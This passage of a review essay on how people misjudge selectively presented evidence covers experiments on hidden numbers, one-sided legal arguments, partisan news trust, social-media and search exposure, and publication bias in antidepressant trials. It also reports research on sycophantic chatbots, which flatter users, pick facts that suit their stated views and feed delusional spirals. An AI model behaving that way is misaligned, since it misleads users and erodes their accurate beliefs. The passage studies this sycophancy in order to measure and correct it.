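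Ghosh and colleagues suggest a practical test that does not depend on their equations. An undecided user can open several separate conversations, expressing a slight leaning one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the bot provides evidence for whichever side she appears to favor, it is probably sycophantic.

The number of sources matters too. The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model hears only from the bot. Suppose she also received honest reports from elsewhere, each as informative as one of the bot's impartial replies. If she were already convinced of the falsehood and the bot could invent facts, she would need more than two outside reports for each bot reply to correct her belief if the bot is sycophantic half the time, and more than five if it always is. Many people read and talk to others that much about subjects they care about. Users in the worst real cases may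 not, since some cut themselves off from family and friends.

### Simulated and real users

Chandra and colleagues argue that if a perfect reasoner like their simulated user is vulnerable to sycophancy, real people must be more so. This does not follow for the naive user, because many real people know that chatbots flatter and may discount what the chatbots say or stop listening. The argument is stronger for the informed user, whose risk is much smaller. Some people who suspect flattery are drawn in anyway. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who recognised that a chatbot was flattering him but still came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

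The sycophancy rate is also hard to match to real systems. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues as evidence that real rates are between 50% and 70%. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but the chatbots changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks the most agreeable fact available, which is how the model's sycophancy rate is defined.

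Real conversations contain kinds of flattery that these simulations omit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed contrary evidence. Such praise is not direct evidence about whether a user's theory is true, but it may make the user less willing to doubt it. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that accounts of sycophancy mostly treat the harm as a matter of beliefs. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out other symptoms, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from other people.

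Konigsberg describes a set of such logs containing 391,562 messages from 19 users who had all reported psychological harm. Logs chosen this way can show what happens in a spiral, but not how many other users had equally flattering conversations and came to no harm.

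## Laboratory experiments on people shown selected evidence

The modellers programmed the naive users and policymakers in the simulations to treat selected reports as a random sample. It is hard to tell from everyday life whether real people do the same, because nobody can calculate what a reader of one-sided news ought to believe. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets both the truth and the selection rule, and can often calculate exactly what a Bayesian would answer.

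Researchers can use such a task to show that an error exists and, by changing one feature at a time, to find its cause. The task cannot show how much the error matters outside the laboratory, where people choose their own sources, may have years of experience with them and can check one against another.

### Estimating an average from selected numbers

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid people at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each subject saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If the guess was "above", the computer then showed every remaining number above 100, adding lower ones only if needed to make up three. If the guess was "below", it did the reverse. Subjects knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before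 they could start.

In one task, the first number was 150 and the computer added 110, 150 and 110. A subject who had guessed "above" could infer that the two hidden numbers were both below 100, since the computer would otherwise have shown them. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the Bayesian estimate is

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who forgets the hidden numbers and averages the four visible ones gets 130. The 74 subjects in this version answered 119 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers and a 70 in place of each hidden one, so they had the same information without having to infer anything. They answered 110 on average.

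Enke scored every answer on a scale where 0 is the Bayesian estimate and 1 is the estimate that ignores the hidden numbers. The average score over eight tasks was 0.49, but few subjects consistently answered halfway between the two estimates. Of the 224 subjects in this version and two similar ones, 150 were not close to Bayesian, and 51 of those ignored the hidden numbers completely or almost completely. Many of the others switched between methods. Among subjects who used the same method in at least three tasks, 87% either gave the Bayesian estimate or ignored the hidden numbers altogether.

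In Bowen and colleagues' climate simulation, everyone slightly underestimates how often their friends have news. Enke's results suggest instead that some people interpret silence correctly and others ignore it. With mostly one-sided friends and weak news, only the people who ignore silence would become certain of something false.

### Why people overlook the hidden numbers

When Enke asked subjects for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% gave the right answer. This is the hardest step in correcting for missing numbers, so it seems unlikely that most subjects knew numbers were missing but were unable to correct for them.

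Subjects may instead have remembered the hidden numbers but forgotten about the selection, and assumed that each hidden number was 100, the average draw. In the example above, this gives an estimate of 120, which was also the median answer. To test this, Enke ran a version with eight numbers in which the computer picked the four visible ones at random, so each hidden number had an expected value of 100. If the visible numbers average 120, the best estimate is 110, and anyone who assumes 100 for each hidden number will get it right. But subjects made the same kind of error as before, and about as often. Many averaged only the visible numbers.

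The error also grew when the arithmetic became harder. In a simple version, every number was either 70 or 130. In a complex version, the low numbers were still 70, but the high ones were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. After a guess of "above", every hidden number was a 70 in both versions, so correcting for them was equally easy. Subjects spent longer on the complex version but neglected the hidden numbers more, by 0.2 to 0.3 on Enke's scale. Enke attributes this to people being less likely to ask what is missing when they are busy calculating.

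Enke reduced the error by adding one line to the instructions and the screen that reminded subjects to also pay attention to the numbers they could not see. The median score fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. The reminder gave subjects no new information, so much of the original error must have come from not thinking about the hidden numbers. The remaining error suggests that some people also had trouble with the reasoning.

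Feedback did not help another 75 subjects, who first did six practice tasks and, after each pair, learned the true average and what they would have earned. They still neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else. This may be because the hidden numbers vary, so a subject who learns that an estimate was too high can blame bad luck, and nothing in the feedback shows that the error came from ignoring those numbers. In an earlier version of the experiment, subjects also saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same information, and most kept their own.

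Enke's subjects could state the selection rule in a quiz, but many did not use it a few minutes later. The theorems about a learner who knows the rule therefore require that the learner also use it when interpreting evidence.

### One side of a lawsuit

People are less likely to forget that there is another side when they are judging a lawsuit. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students short accounts of six legal cases, adapted from real ones. In one, David Thornton, a union representative, was talking to employees on the floor of a drugstore. The manager threatened to have him arrested unless he moved to a back room or left. Thornton refused, the police handcuffed him, and he later sued the store for false arrest.

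Every student read the background to the cases. A "jury" group also read the arguments for both sides and voted. The other students read the plaintiff's argument alone, the defendant's alone or neither, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. For each case, Brenner and colleagues reminded these predictors that the jurors had seen more than they had. The arguments added no new facts and were easy to anticipate. For example, Thornton's side argued that the store had allowed such conversations for three years, and the store argued that the union contract let the manager forbid them.

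Nobody can calculate the Bayesian answer here, because there is no formula for how persuasive an argument will be. However, the average posterior should equal the prior, so over many cases, students who allowed properly for the missing argument would make about the same prediction on average whichever side they had read. But those who read only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Jurors, who had read both, predicted 11.3.

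Students who had read only one side were also slightly more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked each student for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both. The one-sided readers were no more accurate, and those who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people judge their accuracy by how consistent the evidence is, and one lawyer's argument is more consistent than two opposing ones.

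In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video. The two groups who saw only one side differed by 4.9 votes, compared with 2.8 for the written cases. Spoken arguments may be harder to discount, but this experiment used only two of the six cases, which may account for some of the difference.

Brenner and colleagues then found a remedy much like Enke's reminder. They gave 149 students one side of each case and asked half of them, before they made a prediction, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read, so the problem was mostly that they didn't consider the other side until someone asked. When asked whether seeing both sides would make them more confident, 60% of these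 students said it would, but the earlier students' ranges had shown the opposite.

### Trusting a silent source

In both experiments so far, evidence was missing because of how the researchers designed the study. But when a source has something to gain, its silence suggests that it has something to hide. Under the unravelling argument, readers should assume the worst of a source that could have disclosed its information and did not.

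Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information.

Jin and colleagues also asked both players what they believed. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who withheld more did so in line with those beliefs. Receivers also acted closely in line with their beliefs, but many of those beliefs were too favourable to silent senders. So unravelling failed largely because receivers misread silence and senders knew it. In the same way, Grossman's apple sellers would keep leaving the labels off poor boxes if buyers never noticed that unlabelled boxes were bad value.

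Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, so experience may teach people to suspect silence. A receiver can see that the sender has stayed silent and can learn to connect silence with disappointing results. Enke's subjects had no such event to learn from, which may be why practice did not help them. Newspaper readers are usually in an even worse position, because they seldom find out what the paper left out.

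Selection can mislead people even when no source intends it to. An investor who studies other people's past projects may see results only for those that somebody thought worth funding, which are likely to be better than average. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2022) found in *Everyday econometricians* that people learning from others' investments relied heavily on past data, failed to allow for selection and invested too optimistically.

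### News that suits one's party

People may also judge a source by whether they like its message. Models such as Gentzkow and colleagues' show that partisans can come to trust different sources because they hold different beliefs. So if a survey finds that Republicans and Democrats trust different newspapers, neither group is necessarily reasoning badly. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment to rule out differing beliefs as an explanation.

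About 1,000 Americans recruited online answered factual questions on nine politically charged topics. In one question, they estimated the murder rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given that it had been 54 per million in 2008. For each question, participants gave their median estimate, a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their estimate. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the probability that it came from True News.

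A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from this message. Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess must think True News and Fake News each have a 50% chance of sending "higher". So the likelihood ratio is 1, whatever the person believes about crime.

Participants nevertheless rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not, at roughly 62% against 53% on average. The odds they gave that the source was honest were therefore about 1.45 times higher for welcome messages, when they should have been the same. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger for stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust fell between the two. Thaler found the same pattern a year later with new participants.

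On the political topics, people also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News, but they showed no such preference on neutral questions. People's errors tend to be in the direction they would like to believe, so a source that is always wrong often tells them what they want to hear. For example, if a Republican's guess of the murder rate is too high, True News will reply "lower" and Fake News will reply "higher", and many Republicans find "higher" more believable.

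Thaler asked half of the participants to guess again after reading the message. They were more likely to follow a message if it suited their party, and also if it moved them away from the average guess rather than towards it. Opinions can therefore move apart even when people receive no useful information about who is right.

The result depends on participants giving their medians, and some may not have understood the idea. However, Thaler found a similar gap among guesses exactly halfway between the participant's upper and lower bounds, where the mean and median are likely to be close. The experiment identifies an error separate from selection neglect, because participants had no hidden facts to infer. This error could persist in someone who knew exactly how a source selects its evidence.

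### Five chatbots and a number rule

In the mathematical model by Batista and Griffiths, a user wrongly treats examples produced to match her hypothesis as fresh evidence about the world, and grows confident without getting closer to the truth. They tested this on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. In this version the rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two.

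The experiment had three rounds. In each, the participant saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the other two. Batista and Griffiths assigned each person to one of five versions:

| Chatbot | Instructions about sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
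| Random | Use a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Obey the true rule but break the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | None, but praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Obey both the true rule and the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% |
| Default | None | 5.9% |

The confirming chatbot had instructions to use only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so it could mislead people only through its choice of sequences. Suppose a participant proposes even numbers going up by two and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. If the participant knows the chatbot picks sequences to fit the hypothesis, the reply is no evidence for the hypothesis, because the chatbot could have found such a sequence under the broader true rule too.

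A participant who thinks the chatbot picks at random from all the sequences the rule allows will draw a very different conclusion. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, there are 720 ordered sequences of three different even numbers, but only eight of them go up by two. To this participant, the sequence 8-10-12 therefore seems 90 times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so a single reply is enough to make them almost certain of the wrong rule.

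Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one, even though people in the random group were the most likely to find the rule. The groups differed much more because people who saw surprising sequences lost confidence than because those who saw agreeable ones gained it. Being unsure was reasonable for the random group, since most of them were still wrong at the end.

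Batista and Griffiths did not include the most striking comparison, between the random and default chatbots, among the main tests they planned in advance. In those planned tests, people using the default chatbot did significantly worse than people using the disconfirming one, though the one-sided test only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.043). People using the confirming chatbot did not do significantly worse than those using the disconfirming one. This may be because a single counterexample can suggest another wrong rule. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two" but fits "going up in equal steps". A random sequence is more likely to rule out several wrong rules at once.

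Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming chatbots had statistically equivalent discovery rates. Their test treated rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, a wide margin when both rates were below 10%. The results are consistent with the idea that an ordinary chatbot supplies confirming examples, but they do not show that the two chatbots harm discovery equally.

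More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because it is discouraging to see one's ideas fail. This could distort the confidence figures, since those who stayed may have differed from those who left, but it is unlikely to explain the difference in how many people found the rule. Even if a sixth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

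Each person saw only two new sequences, so the experiment could not test the model's prediction that longer conversations make people almost certain of a falsehood. It also did not test whether a warning about how the chatbot picks its examples would have helped. People bring loyalties and fears to questions about politics or their own lives that they don't bring to a number puzzle, and these could make them either harder or easier to sway.

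Batista and Griffiths also describe experiments that are closer to ordinary use. In 2025, Leung and Urminsky found that people searching online often type queries that fit what they already suspect, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The search engine returns matching results, and people neither recognise that their queries were one-sided nor correct for it. The user's wording is therefore part of the rule that selects the evidence, as it is with a sycophantic chatbot.

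Also in 2025, Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Cheng and colleagues found that when people discussed a personal conflict with such chatbots, they became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. These experiments had no known right answer to check users' opinions against, so greater certainty does not by itself prove that users were wrong. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated the sycophantic chatbots as less biased, so they seem to have mistaken agreement for impartiality, as the naive user in the simulations does.

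## Records of what people and readers of science are actually shown

Experimenters can set how one-sided the evidence is in a laboratory, but elsewhere researchers have to measure it, and surveys measure it poorly. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* explains that people overstate how much news they read because reading news is socially desirable, and that they struggle to recall what they found through a feed or search engine. The studies below therefore rely mostly on records of what appeared on people's screens. If the records also include what a person could have seen, researchers can estimate how much friends, ranking software and the person's own clicks each narrowed what they saw.

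### Facebook in 2014

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic made the first large estimate of this kind in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), while working for Facebook. They studied 10.1 million American users who gave their political leaning in their profiles, and 226,000 links to news and politics that users shared over six months. They scored each link by the average leaning of the people who shared it. A link was "cross-cutting" for a liberal if mainly conservatives shared it, and vice versa.

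If liberals had received links from random users, about 45% would have been cross-cutting, but only 24% of the links their friends shared were. Facebook's ranking then made a cross-cutting link 8% less likely than a like-minded one to appear on a liberal's screen, and liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it did appear. For conservatives, ranking made a cross-cutting link 5% less likely to appear, and they were 17% less likely to click on it.

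These percentages work like likelihood ratios, because each stage multiplies the odds that a link is cross-cutting:

| Links | Cross-cutting, for liberals | Change in odds | Cross-cutting, for conservatives | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random users | 45% | | 40% | |
| Shared by friends | 24% | × 0.39 | 35% | × 0.81 |
| Shown after ranking | about 23% | × 0.92 | about 34% | × 0.95 |
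| Clicked | about 21% | × 0.94 | about 30% | × 0.83 |

On a logarithmic scale, which allows the changes to be added together, friends account for nearly nine tenths of the narrowing for liberals. For conservatives, friends account for just under half, clicks for about two fifths and ranking for about a tenth.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. This is clearly true for conservatives, but for liberals, ranking removed slightly more cross-cutting links than their own clicking did. The conclusion also treats a person's friends as given, although Facebook recommends friends. Solomon Messing later acknowledged this in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023).

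### Facebook in 2020

The 2014 data covered only the small minority of users who volunteered a political leaning. For the 2020 election, academics working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, used software that estimated the leaning of every adult user in the United States. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report that the median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources near the middle.

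These sources are lopsided, but the evidence users see may not be, because a cousin's holiday photographs count as like-minded content if the cousin shares the user's politics. Political posts and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. Like-minded sources supplied 55% of the median user's political content and 47% of their news.

Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues used the same project to study political news links across 208 million users. Like Bakshy and colleagues, they compared the links people could have seen with the ones they saw and the ones they engaged with. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that liberals and conservatives largely saw different links, and that Pages and groups divided them more than posts by individual users did. Far more links had an almost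 entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one. Fact-checkers rated very few links false, but 97% of those had more conservative than liberal viewers.

The researchers also reported that ranking increased this segregation, which started a dispute about how to measure it. Their index runs from 0, if both sides see the same things, to 1, if the two audiences do not overlap. Suppose a video site hosts two equally popular videos, one seen only by liberals and the other only by conservatives. Segregation is 0 if researchers count visits to the site as a whole, but 1 if they count each video separately.

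Messing objected in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023) that ranking increased segregation when the researchers counted whole websites, but made no meaningful difference overall when they counted individual web pages. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that ranking raised segregation for links posted by users and Pages, and greatly reduced it for links posted in groups. They added that the cluster of links with a uniformly conservative audience grew after ranking.

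Messing is right about the overall figure, since González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that counting whole websites understates segregation. But the near-zero result averages effects in opposite directions, so it doesn't show that ranking made no difference to individual users. Messing also notes that ranking seemed to give both sides more liberal content, which would narrow what liberals see and broaden what conservatives see.

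Both studies started from the links available to each user, which Facebook's suggestions of friends, Pages and groups had already helped determine. The figures may also understate the role of algorithms today. Since 2020, Facebook has shown users more posts from accounts they don't follow, so software makes choices that friends used to make. The figures also don't carry over to other platforms. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites evidence that ideological segregation is stronger on Facebook than on Reddit, where even people with extreme views interact with a more mixed group.

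### Google Search

Pariser's original example of a filter bubble was a search engine that gave two friends different results. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, tested this with a browser extension that saved the results volunteers saw. They collected 105,327 pages of results from 276 people around the 2018 US elections, and 227,659 from 459 people in 2020. They scored each news site by who shared it on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans).

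The table gives the difference between the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their search results | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| News sites they clicked on in the results | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.21 | 0.13 |

For comparison, Fox News and the more partisan Breitbart are 0.13 apart. The two groups therefore saw very similar sites in their results but chose rather different ones to read.

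The small differences in search results largely disappeared once Robertson and colleagues controlled for people's demographics and the words in their searches. This is good evidence that Google does not create a bubble by guessing its users' politics. But Leung and Urminsky found that people's own wording can also bring them one-sided results. In Robertson and colleagues' sample, the differences were small even before controlling for wording, so one-sided searches cannot have made much difference to the average partisanship of the sites.

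But the scores apply to whole sites, so they have the same weakness that Messing found in the Facebook data. If Google had shown Republicans and Democrats different articles from the same newspaper, the scores would not have shown the difference.

### YouTube

Early critics accused YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers towards extremism. Some researchers had bots or volunteers follow the recommendations blindly and found that the recommendations were ideologically biased. But others studied real viewing histories and found that people did not watch more radical videos over time, and that their viewing matched what they read elsewhere. Neither method compares what a person watched with what the same person would have seen by following the recommendations.

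Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed fixed rules: one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

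The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched mainly centrist videos and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. Thirty additional far-right videos widened the difference by about 0.09 on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The results were similar for viewers on the far left.

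Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, define filter bubble dynamics as a gradual narrowing of diversity over time, which might be expected as the software learns. Hosseinmardi and colleagues saw no such trend over their 60 videos. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

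These results describe YouTube on desktop computers in early 2023. In 2019, YouTube had changed its algorithm in ways that it said cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, so the earlier accusations may have been fair when critics made them. The comparison also can't show what people would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. The real viewers saw recommendations throughout, and years of them may have helped shape the tastes that the study counts as the viewers' own. The experiment does show that someone with a far-right viewing history who let YouTube choose from then on would have seen milder videos.

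### Small groups that averages hide

Average exposure is a poor guide to the people most at risk. If 99 out of 100 people get half their news from each side and the other person gets all of it from one side, that side's average share is 50.5%. A left-wing bubble and a right-wing bubble of the same size also look like balance when researchers average them together. The theorems about false certainty apply to each learner separately, so other people's balanced sources don't protect a learner whose own sources are one-sided.

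Far-right viewing histories of the kind Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied made up only 1.12% of their sample, while 66% of the histories were almost entirely centrist, so they deliberately selected the far-right ones. In a sample the size of Robertson and colleagues' in 2018, a group that made up 1% of the population would have about three members, too few to measure anything reliably. But 1% of YouTube's more than 250 million active users in the United States would be more than 2.5 million people.

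Robertson and colleagues did find such concentration. Visits to unreliable sites made up only 2–3% of the average participant's news visits, but about 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to those sites. These participants were mostly older people who identified as strong Republicans.

On Facebook the heavily one-sided group was larger. Nyhan and colleagues found that 20.6% of users, or about 48 million people, got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. For political content, 29% of users did. Another 23.1% got less than a quarter of what they saw from like-minded sources. They think these figures do not support the worst fears about echo chambers. That is a fair reading of the typical user's feed, but people in the top fifth could still be misled if their sources all left out the same facts.

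Studies can err in the other direction when they record likes and shares, which are easier for outsiders to collect than reading is. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built an imitation social media site with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts in random order. Each post was cut off after about 100 characters, and participants had two minutes to click "Read more", like or share. In one British study and three American ones, people's politics predicted their likes and shares much better than it predicted what they opened to read. Studies that infer what people read from what they endorse therefore tend to exaggerate how one-sided their reading is. However, labels may be more obvious on a real platform than in these truncated posts, and readers there may avoid the other side more.

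### Antidepressant trials

Nobody has a list of all the facts that a fair news feed would contain, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable list of trials for some medicines. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, state in advance how they will analyse it, and then report the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals.

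The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. These are the numbers of trials:

| FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had turned them down.

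Evidence was selected within articles as well as through missing trials, as the 11 trials in the middle of the table show. Their main result, as defined in the plan filed with the FDA, was not statistically significant. The articles led with another result that looked better, and nine of the 11 left out the planned result altogether.

Turner and colleagues measured each drug's benefit as the difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, in standard deviations. The average benefit across all 74 trials was 0.31, according to the FDA's figures. For the published trials alone, it was 0.37 according to the FDA's figures and 0.41 according to the journal articles. Leaving out trials therefore added roughly 0.06, and selective reporting inside the articles added roughly another 0.04. The true average is clearly above zero, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit. A reader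 who took the articles for a fair sample would settle on 0.41, and more articles selected in the same way would make that reader more certain of it.

### How a reader can correct for missing trials

The table of trials also gives the selection rule. A trial that the FDA judged positive had a 97% chance (37 in 38) of appearing as a positive article. Any other trial had a 31% chance of appearing as a positive article, an 8% chance of appearing as a negative one and a 61% chance of not appearing. A reader of one of the positive articles should therefore be only 77% confident (37 in 48) that the FDA judged the trial positive.

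The correction matters more when a reader judges a whole drug. Suppose 80% of the trials of a good drug are positive, against 30% for a poor one, and the reader thinks the drug is equally likely to be good or poor. The reader finds five articles, all positive. A naive reader multiplies the even starting odds by 0.8/0.3 five times, gets about 135 to 1, and is more than 99% sure that the drug is good.

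A reader who knows the publication rates works out how often each kind of drug would produce a positive article. Among published articles, about 98% would be positive for a good drug and 90% for a poor one. Five positive articles are nearly what one would expect either way:

| What the reader knows | Change in odds that the drug is good | Confidence that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Five positive articles, taken as a fair sample | × 135 | 99% |
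| The publication rates, but not the number of trials | × 1.6 | 61% |
| The publication rates, and that there were only five trials | × 12.6 | 93% |
| The publication rates, and that there were eight trials | × 0.45 | 31% |

In the last row, the three missing trials count for more than the five published ones. Unpublished trials are about three times as common for a poor drug as for a good one, so three of them divide the odds that the drug is good by about 28. The articles are the same in every row. Knowing the selection rule stops the reader from being overconfident, but the reader also needs a register of trials to turn the articles into useful evidence, as Gao's model of deleted data would suggest.

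A real reader would have to find out the publication rates, which vary by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* notes that the share of unpublished trials in Turner and colleagues' data ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. A reader who applied the average rates to both drugs would discount the published results too much for fluoxetine and too little for bupropion.

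Readers can learn little about missing trials from the published articles alone. Statisticians often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which sets each trial's result against its size. Small trials vary more by chance, so if the unfavourable small ones are missing, the plot should look lopsided. Visual inspection of the published trials did not suggest this pattern for any of these 12 drugs. Turner and colleagues warn that no known test can reliably detect or rule out selective reporting. A reader with only the journals could have suspected that trials were missing, but would have needed the FDA's files to find out which drugs were most affected.

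### Chatbots that give way

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by disputing a chatbot's answer and recording whether it changes that answer. Most of the changes that Fanous and colleagues recorded in 2025 were from a wrong answer to a right one, so how often a chatbot gives way doesn't measure how often it misleads people. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, and the newer models may give way at different rates.

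A user who wanted to correct for sycophancy, as a reader can correct for unpublished trials, would instead need to know how often the chatbot mentions a fact when it suits the user's stated opinion, compared with when it does not. Researchers could measure this by listing relevant facts on both sides of a question, then asking the chatbot that question many times while professing different views. They could check its answers against the list to see what it left out, as they can use the FDA's register to find unpublished trials.

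### From exposure to belief

If the records show that people with extreme opinions see mostly like-minded content, the content may have made them extreme, or they may have sought it out because they already were. Nyhan and colleagues give this ambiguity as a reason to distrust surveys that link polarised attitudes with like-minded news. Some of the models of source choice also imply that a like-minded feed can be a sensible choice for someone short of time.

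Even a complete record of what someone saw would not show how they interpreted it. Two people with identical feeds can reach different beliefs if only one of them allows for what the sources omit. They may also have heard different things from family, colleagues or television, and no platform records those things.

The size of an imbalance is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing it. For three months around the 2020 election, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content from about 54% to 36% of what some users saw, and they detected no change in those users' political attitudes.

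## Field experiments that change what people see

When two political scientists paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, some of the viewers changed their minds about current events within a month, unlike the Facebook users in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment. In both experiments, and in the others below, the researchers randomly chose whose information to change, so any later difference between the groups should come from that change and not from differences between people who choose different sources.

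### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers in 2020. They paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, and left the other 459 to watch as usual. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the viewers had been watching about 14 hours of Fox's prime-time programmes a week. For four weeks in September, the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and took weekly quizzes to show that they were watching.

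Over the month, Fox concentrated on racial protests, while CNN concentrated on the pandemic and the running of the election. Fox said almost nothing, for example, about infection rates being much higher in the United States than in other countries. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering". Each channel reports what suits its side, so its viewers learn a biased set of facts.

According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), the paid viewers were 10 percentage points less likely than the other group to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot. They were also 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police officers if Biden won. Lempinen adds that they were less likely to think Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes.

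Their attitudes changed less consistently. They rated Donald Trump and other Republican politicians lower and supported voting by mail more strongly. They were also 11 points less likely to say that the president should focus on violent protesters rather than the coronavirus. But they identified with the Republican Party as much as before, didn't trust Biden any more, and kept their views on race, climate change and policing.

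They also became more likely to agree that if Trump made a mistake, Fox would not cover it. So they had learned something about Fox's selection rule, probably because CNN had shown them what Fox left out. A Bayesian who remembered this would treat Fox's silence as weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong. But most of these viewers went back to Fox, and two months later their opinions had gone back too. They may have forgotten what they learned, or started to take Fox's coverage at face value again. The election had also taken place in the meantime, and a small lasting effect would be hard to detect in a group of 763 people.

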